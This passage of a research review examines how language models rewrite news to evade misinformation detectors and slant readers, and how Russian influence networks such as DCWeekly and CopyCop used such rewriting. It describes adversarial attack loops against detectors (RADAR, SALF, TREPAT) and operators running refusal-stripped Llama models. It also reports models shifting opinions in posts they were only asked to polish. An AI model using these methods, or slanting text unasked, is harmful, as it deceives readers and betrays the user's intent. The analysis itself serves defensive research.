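The sum runs over the training articles, with *y* = 1 for a real one and *y* = 0 for a fake. A fake adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss if the detector gives it a 10% chance of being real, and −log 0.1, or about 2.30, if the detector gives it a 90% chance. Confident mistakes therefore add far more to the loss than easy successes, so a loop that finds fakes the detector rates as probably real should produce good training data.

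### What changes between rounds

Each of the five rounds starts from the same 500 real articles and produces 500 new fakes. The detector trains on these fakes and on 500 freshly sampled real articles, for 5,000 training examples in all.

The program first estimates which five words most influenced the detector. A language model then receives those words, the original article, the fake and the detector's score, and writes the critique, which contains reasons and suggestions for the next attempt. The generator also receives one earlier fake that fooled the detector with a *p* above 0.6.

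The generator's parameters hardly change. After each round, it takes one training step on one successful fake. The step after round five comes too late to affect the detector, so only four steps can matter, and nearly all of the generator's improvement must come from the critiques and examples.

Ma and colleagues compared RADAR with two simpler ways of training the same detector, both of which use fakes from an unchanging generator. One trains the detector once on 2,500 fakes, and the other spreads the training over five rounds. The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC with retrieval on two sets of test fakes. GPT-4o wrote the first set in Chen and colleagues' loop, and GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 OpenAI model, wrote the second.

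| Training method | Generator in training | GPT-4o fakes | GPT-5.3 Instant fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | Qwen3 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.713 | 0.659 |
| | Phi-3.5 | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| Five rounds, generator fixed | Qwen3 | 0.714 | 0.639 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.683 | 0.632 |
| | Phi-3.5 | 0.699 | 0.665 |
| RADAR | Qwen3 | 0.742 | 0.692 |
| | Gemma 3 | 0.751 | 0.694 |
| | Phi-3.5 | 0.756 | 0.696 |

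Retrieved evidence contributes more to RADAR's performance than feedback does. Removing retrieval from the detector lowered RADAR's score on the GPT-4o fakes by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the generator. Removing it from the generator lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.10, and removing both the critiques and the examples of successful fakes lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

Retrieved evidence can help even when it isn't a near copy of the article. Ma and colleagues grouped the test articles by how much wording they shared with the closest retrieved passage. Retrieval raised ROC-AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 in the three groups with moderate to high overlap, but did not change it in the group with the least. If no newspaper has written about the library's roof, RADAR's search won't help with the altered notice.

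### How solid the improvement is

Ma and colleagues leave repeated runs with different random seeds to future work, so they don't report how much the scores vary by chance, but their results allow a rough guess. Without the critiques and examples, RADAR is almost the same as five rounds with a fixed generator. The known difference is the four single-example training steps, though the generator's access to related articles may also differ. Yet the two procedures' scores differ by 0.049 in one direction with Qwen3 and by 0.042 in the other with Gemma 3. The full version of RADAR beats the five-round baseline by between 0.028 and 0.068, so chance could account for a good part of its lead.

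The choice of three retrieved passages is another reason for caution. Ma and colleagues chose three after comparing scores for one, three and five. The scores for three are identical to the main results, so they evidently made the choice on the test set. With five passages, RADAR scored 0.683, 0.721 and 0.705, about level with the best baselines in the table. They don't report baseline scores for one or five passages.

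RADAR beat both baselines with all three generators, with and without retrieval, on both sets of fakes. These 24 comparisons aren't independent, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be pure luck. RADAR probably does help, though the experiments don't establish how much.

### Do the gains carry over to other attackers?

Both test sets came from models that RADAR hadn't trained against, so the gains carry over to other generators, at least in part. RADAR scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower on the GPT-5.3 Instant fakes than on the GPT-4o ones, but still scored at least 0.03 higher than the better baseline. A score of 0.69 is weak because it is closer to guessing than to perfect detection.

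However, neither attacker was responding to RADAR. GPT-4o wrote its fakes in 2024 to fool a different detector, and GPT-5.3 Instant got no feedback. The evidence therefore covers new generators, but not attackers who adapt to RADAR. The natural next test would be to run Chen and colleagues' loop against the finished RADAR detector and measure how far its score falls over six rounds.

Better search may improve detection more than adversarial training does. On the final GPT-4o fakes, GPT-4o scored 0.649 with the news collection, well below RADAR's 0.742 to 0.756, though those fakes had been selected to fool GPT-4o. With Google, it scored 0.861 without any training on fakes. The comparison is rough because the two studies retrieved evidence differently and Google could have returned later reports.

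### Changing instructions instead of parameters

Tian, Ho and Chen (2025), in *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, set a generator against a detector in a similar way, but without training any model. Their system, SALF, instead revises the written instructions that the generator and detector follow. The generator launders articles that are already false, rewriting them without changing their meaning.

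SALF's detector is a debate between copies of a language model. Some argue that an article is true, others argue that it is fake, and another judges which side made the better case. The generator's side then uses the debate to identify what exposed the fake and revises the generator's instructions. The detector's instructions change only after it misses a fake. The system then extracts the strategy from the generator's instructions, which a real defender would seldom have, and gives it to the debaters who argue that articles are fake.

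The attacker gained far more than the defender. Tian and colleagues tested the rewritten fake news on five other detectors, whose F1 for fake news fell by an average of 53.4% on Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media posts, and 34.2% on GossipCop, a set of English celebrity news. Scores fell most for language models given only instructions. The F1 of GPT-4o mini, which also ran SALF's debates, fell from 0.673 to 0.186 on Weibo21. The F1 of ENDEF, a small classifier with special training, fell from 0.711 to 0.495 on Weibo21 and only from 0.611 to 0.587 on GossipCop.

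The revised debate detector caught 21.7% of polished fakes on Weibo21, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% on GossipCop, up from 44.9%. But the test contained only fakes, so it didn't measure how often the detector flags genuine news. That rate may have risen too, because the debate's sceptical side now has new material to argue with.

People also had trouble spotting the polished fakes. Tian and colleagues had evaluators judge 100 polished fakes and 100 real articles from each dataset. On GossipCop, the evaluators' accuracy was 48.0% and their F1 for fakes was 0.214, which implies that they caught about 14 of the 100 fakes. The same calculation gives about 40 for Weibo21. The figures for unpolished GossipCop articles, an accuracy of 81.2% and an F1 of 0.615, can't both come from an equal mix of real and fake articles, so it is uncertain how much polishing lowered the evaluators' performance.

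### Attackers with few attempts

RADAR's generator receives a critique of every fake that fails to fool the detector, including the words that exposed it. An attacker posting to a social network would probably learn only whether the post stayed up, and might lose the account after too many attempts. Earlier attacks on text classifiers sometimes needed several thousand queries to succeed once.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) limited the attacker to 50 queries per text, based on estimates that platforms accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. Its method, TREPAT, changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so, like SALF, it is laundering when the text is false.

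TREPAT has a language model rephrase short fragments of the text. A program then breaks each rephrasing into small separate edits and tries them in combination, keeping the five most promising versions at each stage, until the classifier changes its verdict. Przybyła and colleagues tested it on classifiers for propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news. Each result gets a score made up of three numbers between 0 and 1:

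score = confusion × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling

Each rewrite's score is its confusion, which is 1 if the classifier's verdict changed and 0 if it didn't, multiplied by two similarity scores. A rewrite that fools the classifier with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72, while one that fails scores 0 however faithful it is to the original. Within the query limit, TREPAT did better than earlier methods, which mostly replace single words. Its advantage was largest on news articles, because a long article has too many possible edits for a method that tries them one by one.

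The limit of 50 is realistic, but the feedback is less so. TREPAT chooses the most promising versions using the classifier's probability, which a platform has no reason to show its users. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only yes-or-no answers and allowed only ten queries. In their attack, one language model rewrites the text without changing its meaning, and another revises the strategy after each answer. The attack succeeded between 19.95% and 40.34% of the time against modern misinformation checkers that use language models and look up evidence. Most attempts failed, but these checkers are newer and better informed than TREPAT's targets, and the attacker got less feedback from each query.

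*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced the test framework that TREPAT uses, found that classifiers built on newer and larger language models were usually easier to fool than their predecessors. It also found that attacks often left the text malformed or useless as misinformation, a problem that rewriting with language models should reduce.

### The same loop improves the attacker

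Training a detector in a loop like RADAR's also produces a better generator of fakes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend logging, human review and limits on use for anyone who runs the generator. They don't report how often its fakes fooled the detector in each round, so it is hard to tell how much more dangerous the loop made the generator. The generator's parameters barely changed, which suggests that most of the danger comes from the method and access to a detector, and that withholding the trained generator would achieve little.

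Researchers disagree about how much of their work to release. Chen and colleagues published their code and data, arguing that defenders need access to strong attacks to prepare for them. Tian and colleagues give their code and remaining prompts only to verified researchers who ask.

Keeping the detector's reasons secret would help somewhat. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, two rounds of rewriting with full reasons lowered GPT-4o's ROC-AUC to 0.769, compared with 0.820 when the attacker had only the same detector's scores. But fact-checkers normally publish their reasons, because readers have little cause to believe a verdict without them.

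Query limits restrict practice against a platform's own detector, but an attacker can practise without limit on a private one, and fakes that fool one detector often fool others. Llama 3.1 and the two Gemini models were not used in Chen and colleagues' loop, yet all three did worse on its last fakes than on its first. Platforms therefore have reason to keep retraining their detectors on new attacks. The smaller losses with Google suggest that it also helps to check articles against evidence that an attacker's practice detector is unlikely to share.

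## Changing the tone or slant of a text

Checking an article against other reports exposes a falsehood only if the article contains one. A rewrite can also mislead with true statements, by leaving things out, giving one side of a dispute or using emotional language. Suppose somebody rewrites the library notice like this:

> The town library shut its readers out for six weeks this spring. It now says that it will reopen on 3 May.

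A fact-checker will find that the length of the closure and the reopening date both match the library's notice. But the rewrite leaves out the roof repairs, and a reader who doesn't know about them may conclude that the library is badly run.

### Why fact checking misses slant

Fact-checkers usually work claim by claim. Let *F* be the set of facts in the source text and *S* the facts that the rewrite keeps. If everything in *F* is true and the rewrite adds nothing, every claim in *S* is true as well, whatever the rewriter dropped. The harm comes from a conclusion *q* that readers draw for themselves, such as "the library is badly run":

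P(*q* | *S*) > P(*q* | *F*)

Someone who knows only the selected facts will find *q* more likely than someone who knows all the facts. A claim-by-claim check never tests *q*, because the text doesn't state it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking by formal logic, treats this as a limit of such methods, because a claim can be logically sound and still lead readers to infer more than the premises support.

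Omission alone is a poor sign of harm, since every news report leaves something out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions into eight types, including missing background, comparisons and viewpoints. One type, simplifying complex issues, was more common in genuine news than in misinformation.

A detector therefore has to work out which missing fact matters. In *Latent Causal Void*, Li, Jian and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each sentence of an article with other recent reports and describe what the sentence left out. A classifier that used these descriptions beat the best earlier omission-aware method by 2.56 points of macro-F1 in English and 2.84 in Chinese. The test sets covered misinformation in general, so these gains don't directly measure how well the method finds misleading omissions. The method also depends on finding another report that mentions the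 roof.

### Slant with every fact in place

A rewriter can slant a text without leaving anything out. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, had a model slant 60 news articles by three methods, each at three strengths, for 540 versions in all. Applied to the library notice, the methods would be:

- loaded wording, such as "a mere three weeks" for the loan period;
- a change of emphasis on who acted, such as "the library kept its members out" in place of "repairs kept members out";
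- a change of order, so that the notice opens with the closure and mentions the reopening last.

Liu then asked three 2026 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families to identify the slant and write a neutral version. The models kept the facts fairly well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but undid only 4 to 7% of the slanting edits. Even when a model correctly identified the method and direction of the slant, it undid only 7.1% of the edits. Loaded wording was the easiest kind of slant to detect, and changes of order were the hardest to undo. Kimi, the best at recognising slant, also reported it in 75% of the articles that had none.

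These figures may understate how much slant the models removed, because a model might make an article fairer without reversing any particular edit. Still, they suggest that asking a model for a neutral version is an unreliable way to remove slant.

Slant can also sway a model that acts as a judge. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the framing of headlines changed how misleading four Chinese models judged them to be and how severe they judged the problem. Giving the models the full article reduced the bias in severity by 54 to 80%, but wouldn't help if the article had the same slant as its headline. In *RCMN* (2026), models given a claim and its context could often identify the emotional tone and likely intention, but were much less reliable at explaining how a message misled when the explanation depended on missing information.

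### What readers notice

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), published at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, tested whether people notice such changes. The study used a single news article about local emergency managers who no longer count on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to produce four versions of the article, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing. The balanced versions gave at least two perspectives, while the one-sided versions left out opposing views or played them down. Two other models and three human reviewers checked the rewrites. A different group of 45 people then read each version, and another 45 read the original, for a total of 225 participants.

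The table shows the average ratings participants gave before learning that a model had rewritten the article. They rated bias, trustworthiness and imbalance of argument from 1 to 7, and the emotions from 1 to 5.

| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Imbalance | Disgust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 | 2.62 | 2.84 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
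| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 | 3.36 | 3.53 |

Readers hardly noticed the missing viewpoints, giving the neutral, one-sided version almost the same bias score as the original. Extreme tone had a clearer effect on emotions. Both extreme versions caused significantly more disgust than the original, and the extreme, one-sided version also caused more anxiety. The rewrites could therefore upset readers without making them noticeably more suspicious of the article.

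The study was too small to rule out modest effects on suspicion. Ratings on its later questions had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the bias ratings varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 45 would be:

1.3 × √(2/45) ≈ 0.27

A difference of less than about half a point would therefore usually not be statistically significant. Some participants may also have paid little attention, and careless ratings would make the versions look more alike than they were. Participants rated the original as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, which could mean they tended to rate everything highly. The researchers threw out 115 of the 225 sets of written answers for faults such as copied text, irrelevance or signs of AI authorship, but kept the numerical ratings.

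After the first round of ratings, the researchers told participants in the four rewritten conditions about the model's role, showed them the original article and asked for new ratings. Average trust fell by about 0.26 points, a small but statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.042), while ratings of bias barely changed. The paper's abstract says that disclosure improved trust, but the results show the opposite. Trust in the extreme, one-sided version fell from 5.42 to 4.87 and trust in the neutral, balanced version rose from 5.27 to 5.49, although neither change was significant by itself.

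Participants saw the original at the same time as the disclosure, so the drop may have come from comparing the two texts rather than from learning about the model. The disclosure also seems to have made them suspicious of every version. On average they gave 4.84 out of 7 to the statement that somebody had clearly altered the article to push an agenda, and ratings of intent and ethics didn't differ significantly between versions. Telling readers that a model was involved may therefore do little to help them distinguish a slanted rewrite from a fair one.

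*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested rewrites meant to make partisan news more acceptable to the other side. Replacing loaded words with synonyms had no detectable effect on readers, but reframing the issue changed conservative readers' judgements of liberal news on all four measures. Readers simulated by a language model responded strongly even to the synonyms, so a model's estimate of how well a rewrite persuades is a poor substitute for a test on people.

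### Tone as a disguise

Changing a false article's tone can also help it get past a detector. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* measured this by making genuine articles sound negative and fake ones sound positive. Rewriting the fake articles was laundering, since they were already false.

RoBERTa, a small classifier, had the largest drop. Its F1 on political news fell 21.5 points, from 81.3 to 59.8. SheepDog, a detector trained to be less sensitive to a publisher's style, lost 11.5 points. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which had no special training for the task, lost about five points each but were less accurate to begin with. On celebrity news, the four detectors lost between 4 and 16 points.

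In a further test with Llama 3.1, neutral rewrites were the most effective at hiding fake political articles. The model detected 22 of 45 fake articles in their original form, but missed ten of those 22 after a neutral rewrite, four after a positive one and two after a negative one. It classified all 45 genuine articles correctly in their original form, but labelled 13 of them as fake after a negative rewrite. Llama 3.1 apparently treated a neutral tone as a sign that an article was genuine.

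The proposed remedy, AdSent, uses a language model to rewrite every article in a neutral tone before the detector trains on it or classifies it, so tone can no longer influence the result. On neutral versions of the political articles, AdSent scored 87.8, compared with 83.0 for SheepDog. On neutral celebrity news, it scored about 78, while the best alternative scored 70. It did as well as SheepDog on the original political articles, so the rewriting didn't seem to reduce accuracy.

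The political test set had only 90 articles, and AdSent's lead over SheepDog there is just four articles. AdSent's detector is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, while SheepDog is built on the much smaller RoBERTa. Without results for the same Llama model trained on the original articles, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from neutral training text and how much from the larger model.

Rewriting for tone can also introduce errors. The expert who checked 30 of the rewrites found factual changes in three of the ten negative ones, mostly in quotations, but none in the ten neutral ones. An attacker who wants only a harsher tone may therefore also produce false quotations.

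AdSent protects detectors that check whether a text is false, but it would make a slanted library notice harder to catch, because it removes the hostile wording without restoring the omitted mention of roof repairs. Training detectors to ignore style has the same drawback when the slant itself is the harm.

### Machine-written abuse

Making a text abusive is a cruder change of tone. Pletenev and colleagues trained programs to rewrite toxic language as clean text, and the programs did worse when trained on machine-written abuse. A classifier trained on the same repetitive insults could have similar trouble.

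The researchers took neutral sentences from ParaDetox and negative reviews from another collection, and had five models write toxic versions of them. They then trained the same small language model, BART, on each resulting dataset and tested it on toxic sentences written by people. They scored its output on whether it removed the toxicity, kept the meaning and read fluently, and combined the three into a joint score.

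BART scored 0.481 after training on human examples. After training on machine-written abuse, it scored 0.428 to 0.459 when the source texts were neutral sentences and 0.322 to 0.362 when they were negative reviews.

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the machine-written data. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the machine-written datasets contained between 293 and 386. The datasets differed more in how often they repeated the same words. The most common swear word in one model's dataset appeared 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 for the most common one in the human data. A model trained repeatedly on the same few words may learn to remove them without learning to recognise abuse more generally. After training on human data, BART left 34 different insults in its output on the test sentences, compared with between 36 and 49 after training on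 machine-written data.

Variety is probably only part of the explanation, since the dataset with 293 different insults led to a higher score (0.451) than one with 386 (0.338). The reviews scored lower largely because models often distorted the meaning of a negative review when they added abuse to it. The human examples also had an advantage over the reviews because they came from the same collection as the test sentences. The fairest comparison is with the neutral ParaDetox sentences, where machine-written data lowered the joint score by 5 to 11%.

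Other work suggests that the problem is common but avoidable. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human-written and machine-written training data for classifiers in many languages. The two worked about equally well up to 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human data kept improving the results, while the benefit of adding machine-written data levelled off. The researchers had not tried to vary the machine-written examples. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which guides the generation of toxic text more closely, reports that its examples can be as useful as human-written ones when those are scarce.

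Newer models don't necessarily write with a more human vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that GPT-4.5 and o4-mini differed more from human writers in their patterns of word use than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The study covered ordinary writing, not abuse, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Slant that nobody asked for

Models can change a text's slant even when the user doesn't want them to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the source's framing in 14.5 to 16% of their summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%.

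Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. Models from all five families tested shifted the opinions expressed. Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism.

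Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how such shifts could spread. Each person's opinion is a number *x* between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and the AI moves every post part of the way towards its own neutral point, *ν*:

*f*(*x*) = *m* *x* + (1 − *m*) *ν*

The closer *m* is to 1, the lighter the edit. At each step, people form a new opinion by giving weight *λ* to the opinion they started with and weight 1 − *λ* to the edited posts they read. In the simplest case, everyone starts with the same opinion, *x*₀, and has the same *λ*. Opinions then settle at *x*\*, where:

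*x*\* − *x*₀ = (*ν* − *x*₀) × (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*) / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*m*)

With *x*₀ = 0.5, *ν* = 0.8, *m* = 0.9 and *λ* = 0.2, the AI's first edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53, but opinions eventually settle at about 0.586, almost three times as far from the start. The shift grows because people absorb part of each change, and the AI then edits posts that already reflect it.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the model assumes that the AI edits every post and that nobody notices or resists. But it shows why an edit too slight to affect one reader much could still matter on a large platform, and that slant can do harm without an attacker.

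### Where persuasion ends and harm begins

Whether a slanted but accurate rewrite counts as an attack depends on what counts as harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh for themselves, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation always does some harm, even if it fails, because it doesn't respect people's right to make up their own minds. By that standard, leaving out any mention of the roof repairs so that readers will blame the library is manipulation.

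*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) argues that the framing of news headlines shapes how readers interpret an event, which affects their freedom of thought, and can also keep important information from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists see manipulation as harmful in itself because its targets aren't in control of their own behaviour, but it is still hard to distinguish from legitimate influence.

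A 2024 paper in *Science* also provides evidence that accurate content can do more damage than false content. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of Facebook posts on people's willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, the researchers surveyed thousands of people about headlines from 130 vaccine stories. Knowledge at Wharton's *Biased news can be more dangerous than fake news on social media* reports that unflagged content that encouraged doubts about the vaccine had 46 times the impact of misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. The estimate takes reach into account, so it doesn't mean that a typical unflagged post was 46 times as persuasive.

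The same finding supports the main objection to treating slant as an attack. One example of damaging content was an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination, which is rare but a legitimate subject for news. Campaigners, columnists and lawyers select facts and choose loaded words all the time, and using a language model for this doesn't obviously make it worse. A rule against slanted rewriting would also require someone to decide which omissions matter, and that person might be partisan too.

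Much of this speech is legal. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects harmful AI-generated content. Such protection would limit what the government may ban, but it wouldn't make the content harmless. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Much slanted rewriting would probably fall below that threshold. Tsirtsis and colleagues think existing EU legislation may not be enough to deal with small biases that build up across a platform.

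Counting manipulative techniques isn't enough to determine harm either. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, most of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with a chatbot. How often the chatbot used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

The objection is strongest when readers know whose opinion they are getting. If a library member signs an angry letter to the local paper, readers can allow for the writer's grievance, even if the letter never mentions the roof. Readers can't do this if someone passes off the same words as the library's own notice, or spreads them through a network of sham news sites, as CopyCop does with partisan rewrites. It seems reasonable to treat the disguised versions as attacks and the signed letter as ordinary speech,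 but a detector given only the text can't distinguish them if the wording is identical.

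## Rewritten news in real influence campaigns

DCWeekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional, and most of its articles came from other outlets. The operators planted more than a dozen invented stories among these articles, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

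A site like this can publish a great deal without changing many minds. Suppose it publishes *N* articles, each article reaches *r* readers on average, and reading one shifts a reader's beliefs by *e* on average. The total effect on beliefs is then roughly:

*B* = *N* × *r* × *e*

Operators gain nothing by doubling their output if the average readership halves. Researchers have good figures for *N*, a few for *e* and very little data on *r*.

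### DCWeekly switches from copying to rewriting

The Clemson researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of DCWeekly's posts before the site was exposed. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) analyses the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

Until 20 September 2023, every article on the site was copied from a small group of other sites, mainly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators changed little except the name of the source. From that date the wording was new, and searches for phrases from the articles found no matches. But many articles still had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere that day, usually by Fox News or Russian state media. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Models often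 misstate their own version, so the notice is stronger evidence that the operators used a language model than that the model was GPT-3.

After the switch, DCWeekly published about 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the new output with the busier period before the slowdown to avoid exaggerating the increase.

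Rewriting probably raised output by giving DCWeekly more articles to use, since copying already took very little effort. Copying had limited the site to articles that already had the right slant, and it had relied on a few sites for them. With rewriting, the operators could take an ordinary news report, or a translated Russian one, and add the slant themselves. Notes that the model left in some articles mention a cynical tone towards the US government and a favourable view of Republicans.

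The operators also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use, so faster selection may account for some of the increase. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the operation hiring more people.

### Did the range of topics widen?

Wack and colleagues report that DCWeekly's topics became more diverse. They used a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

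*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in the article. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and an even mixture of topics has the highest possible value. Average entropy rose by about 55% after the switch, from 0.29 to 0.45, though the paper describes this as almost double.

This average measures how much each article mixes topics, not how varied the site is. A site that covered all 28 topics would score 0 if each article kept to a single topic. The rise could therefore come from a model adding political remarks to articles on other subjects.

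Wack and colleagues had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each DCWeekly article implied statements such as "The text mentions guns". Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, for crime from 0.61 to 0.83 and for international news from 0.70 to 0.83. The score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October probably explains part of this, but the scores for guns and crime still rose considerably after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. DCWeekly's topics clearly shifted, and it drew on a wider range of outlets. It is uncertain whether the operators wanted more stories about guns or simply got them along with the new sources.

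### How persuasive the rewrites were

To estimate the effect on readers, Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed the articles to a sample of US adults balanced by age, gender and party, 880 of whom remained in the final analysis. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. The study adapted the agreement measure from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024).

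Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (*p* = 0.513).

A difference that isn't significant can still be large if the study is small, so it helps to work out what this one could have missed. A *p*-value of 0.513 corresponds to about 0.65 standard errors:

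standard error ≈ 0.012 / 0.65 ≈ 0.018

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.02 to 0.05, which is consistent with only a small difference in credibility for these twenty articles. The interval accounts for chance differences between participants, but apparently not for chance in which ten articles were chosen from each period.

The rewrites were compared with articles from established partisan outlets, so doing about as well is an achievement for the operators. But the participants read the articles because the researchers asked them to, and they gave their opinions straight afterwards. The survey is evidence about *e*, the effect on someone who reads an article. It doesn't measure how many Americans read DCWeekly, or whether readers still agreed with it a month later.

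### CopyCop

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) links DCWeekly to a network of about a dozen sites, including ones that posed as local newspapers in Boston, Miami and London. Several shared security certificates, and they used the same server to count their visitors. Recorded Future, which named the network CopyCop, sells threat intelligence and recommends its own products in the report as a defence, so it has a commercial reason to make the threat look serious. However, Clemson's researchers had found the network first, and VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, later reached similar conclusions about how the sites worked.

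Recorded Future names John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, as DCWeekly's operator. Dougan has said that the newer sites were his too but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. Recorded Future reports that the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury have since linked him to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The evidence that CopyCop rewrote mainstream news comes largely from its operators' mistakes. More than 90 articles on one site still contained their instruction to the model, which asked for a conservative slant against the French government's policies. All of these articles drew on *La Croix* and TV5Monde, two respectable French outlets. Other articles included a model's standard disclaimers. Some pictures had Cyrillic file names that matched headlines on Gazeta.ru, a Russian news site. When a picture was taken from another outlet,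 the text with it nearly always came from the same article.

By March 2024, the sites had uploaded a total of more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's. New articles appeared every hour, which suggests that software did at least some of the publishing.

In the three days after Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May 2024, CopyCop registered 120 new websites, according to the company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The sites had more than 1,000 invented journalists between them and published altered versions of other outlets' articles within 24 hours. Recorded Future found that the sources were now mostly conservative American outlets, such as Breitbart and the *New York Post*, along with Russian state media. Fewer articles contained leftover model text, perhaps because the operators had read about their mistakes.

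Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 sites added to the network between January and September 2025, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. One group of sites posed as a fact-checking organisation.

The number of websites is a poor measure of a campaign's activity, however. CopyCop registered 35 American-themed sites in January 2025. By September, only six of them had carried one of the campaign's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished news. Recorded Future thinks most sites accumulate machine-written articles like this until the operators need somewhere to publish an invented story.

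### The move to self-hosted models

CopyCop's early articles contained signs that the operators had used OpenAI's models. By 2025, Recorded Future thought the operators were probably running versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on their own servers. Other people had modified these versions to keep them from refusing requests, so neither Meta's safety training nor a ban from OpenAI would stop the operators.

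Some evidence suggests that Dougan used a self-hosted model. At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. A French television interview showed some of his code, which called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Researchers also found that a web address connected to him hosted a login page for the kind of chat interface people use with self-hosted models.

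The evidence for which version of the model the operators used is weaker. According to a message left in one article, the model's training data ended in January 2023. Recorded Future matched this to a Llama model whose data ended in March 2023, and named the two most popular uncensored versions as candidates. But models often give incorrect dates for their own training data, and popularity is only a rough guide to which version a single group chose.

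Self-hosting also seems to have made the output worse. Removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions, and some CopyCop sites published model replies that requested a clearer source text instead of rewriting the article. Using a small model may have contributed too. Much better open-weight models are now available, so these mistakes may not last.

### Traces of rewriting in 2,646 French articles

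Recorded Future's reports quote selected articles, whereas Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected as many of the campaign's French articles as they could and looked for traces of how the campaign had made them. Their collection, PROPAGIA, has 2,646 articles from 84 websites, published between December 2024 and December 2025. They attribute the articles to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads much of its material through CopyCop, though Recorded Future treats the two names as synonyms. The sites were already disappearing when the researchers collected the articles, so PROPAGIA isn't a representative sample.

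Icard and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.6, search the articles for text that shouldn't have been there. It found some on 50 of the 84 sites:

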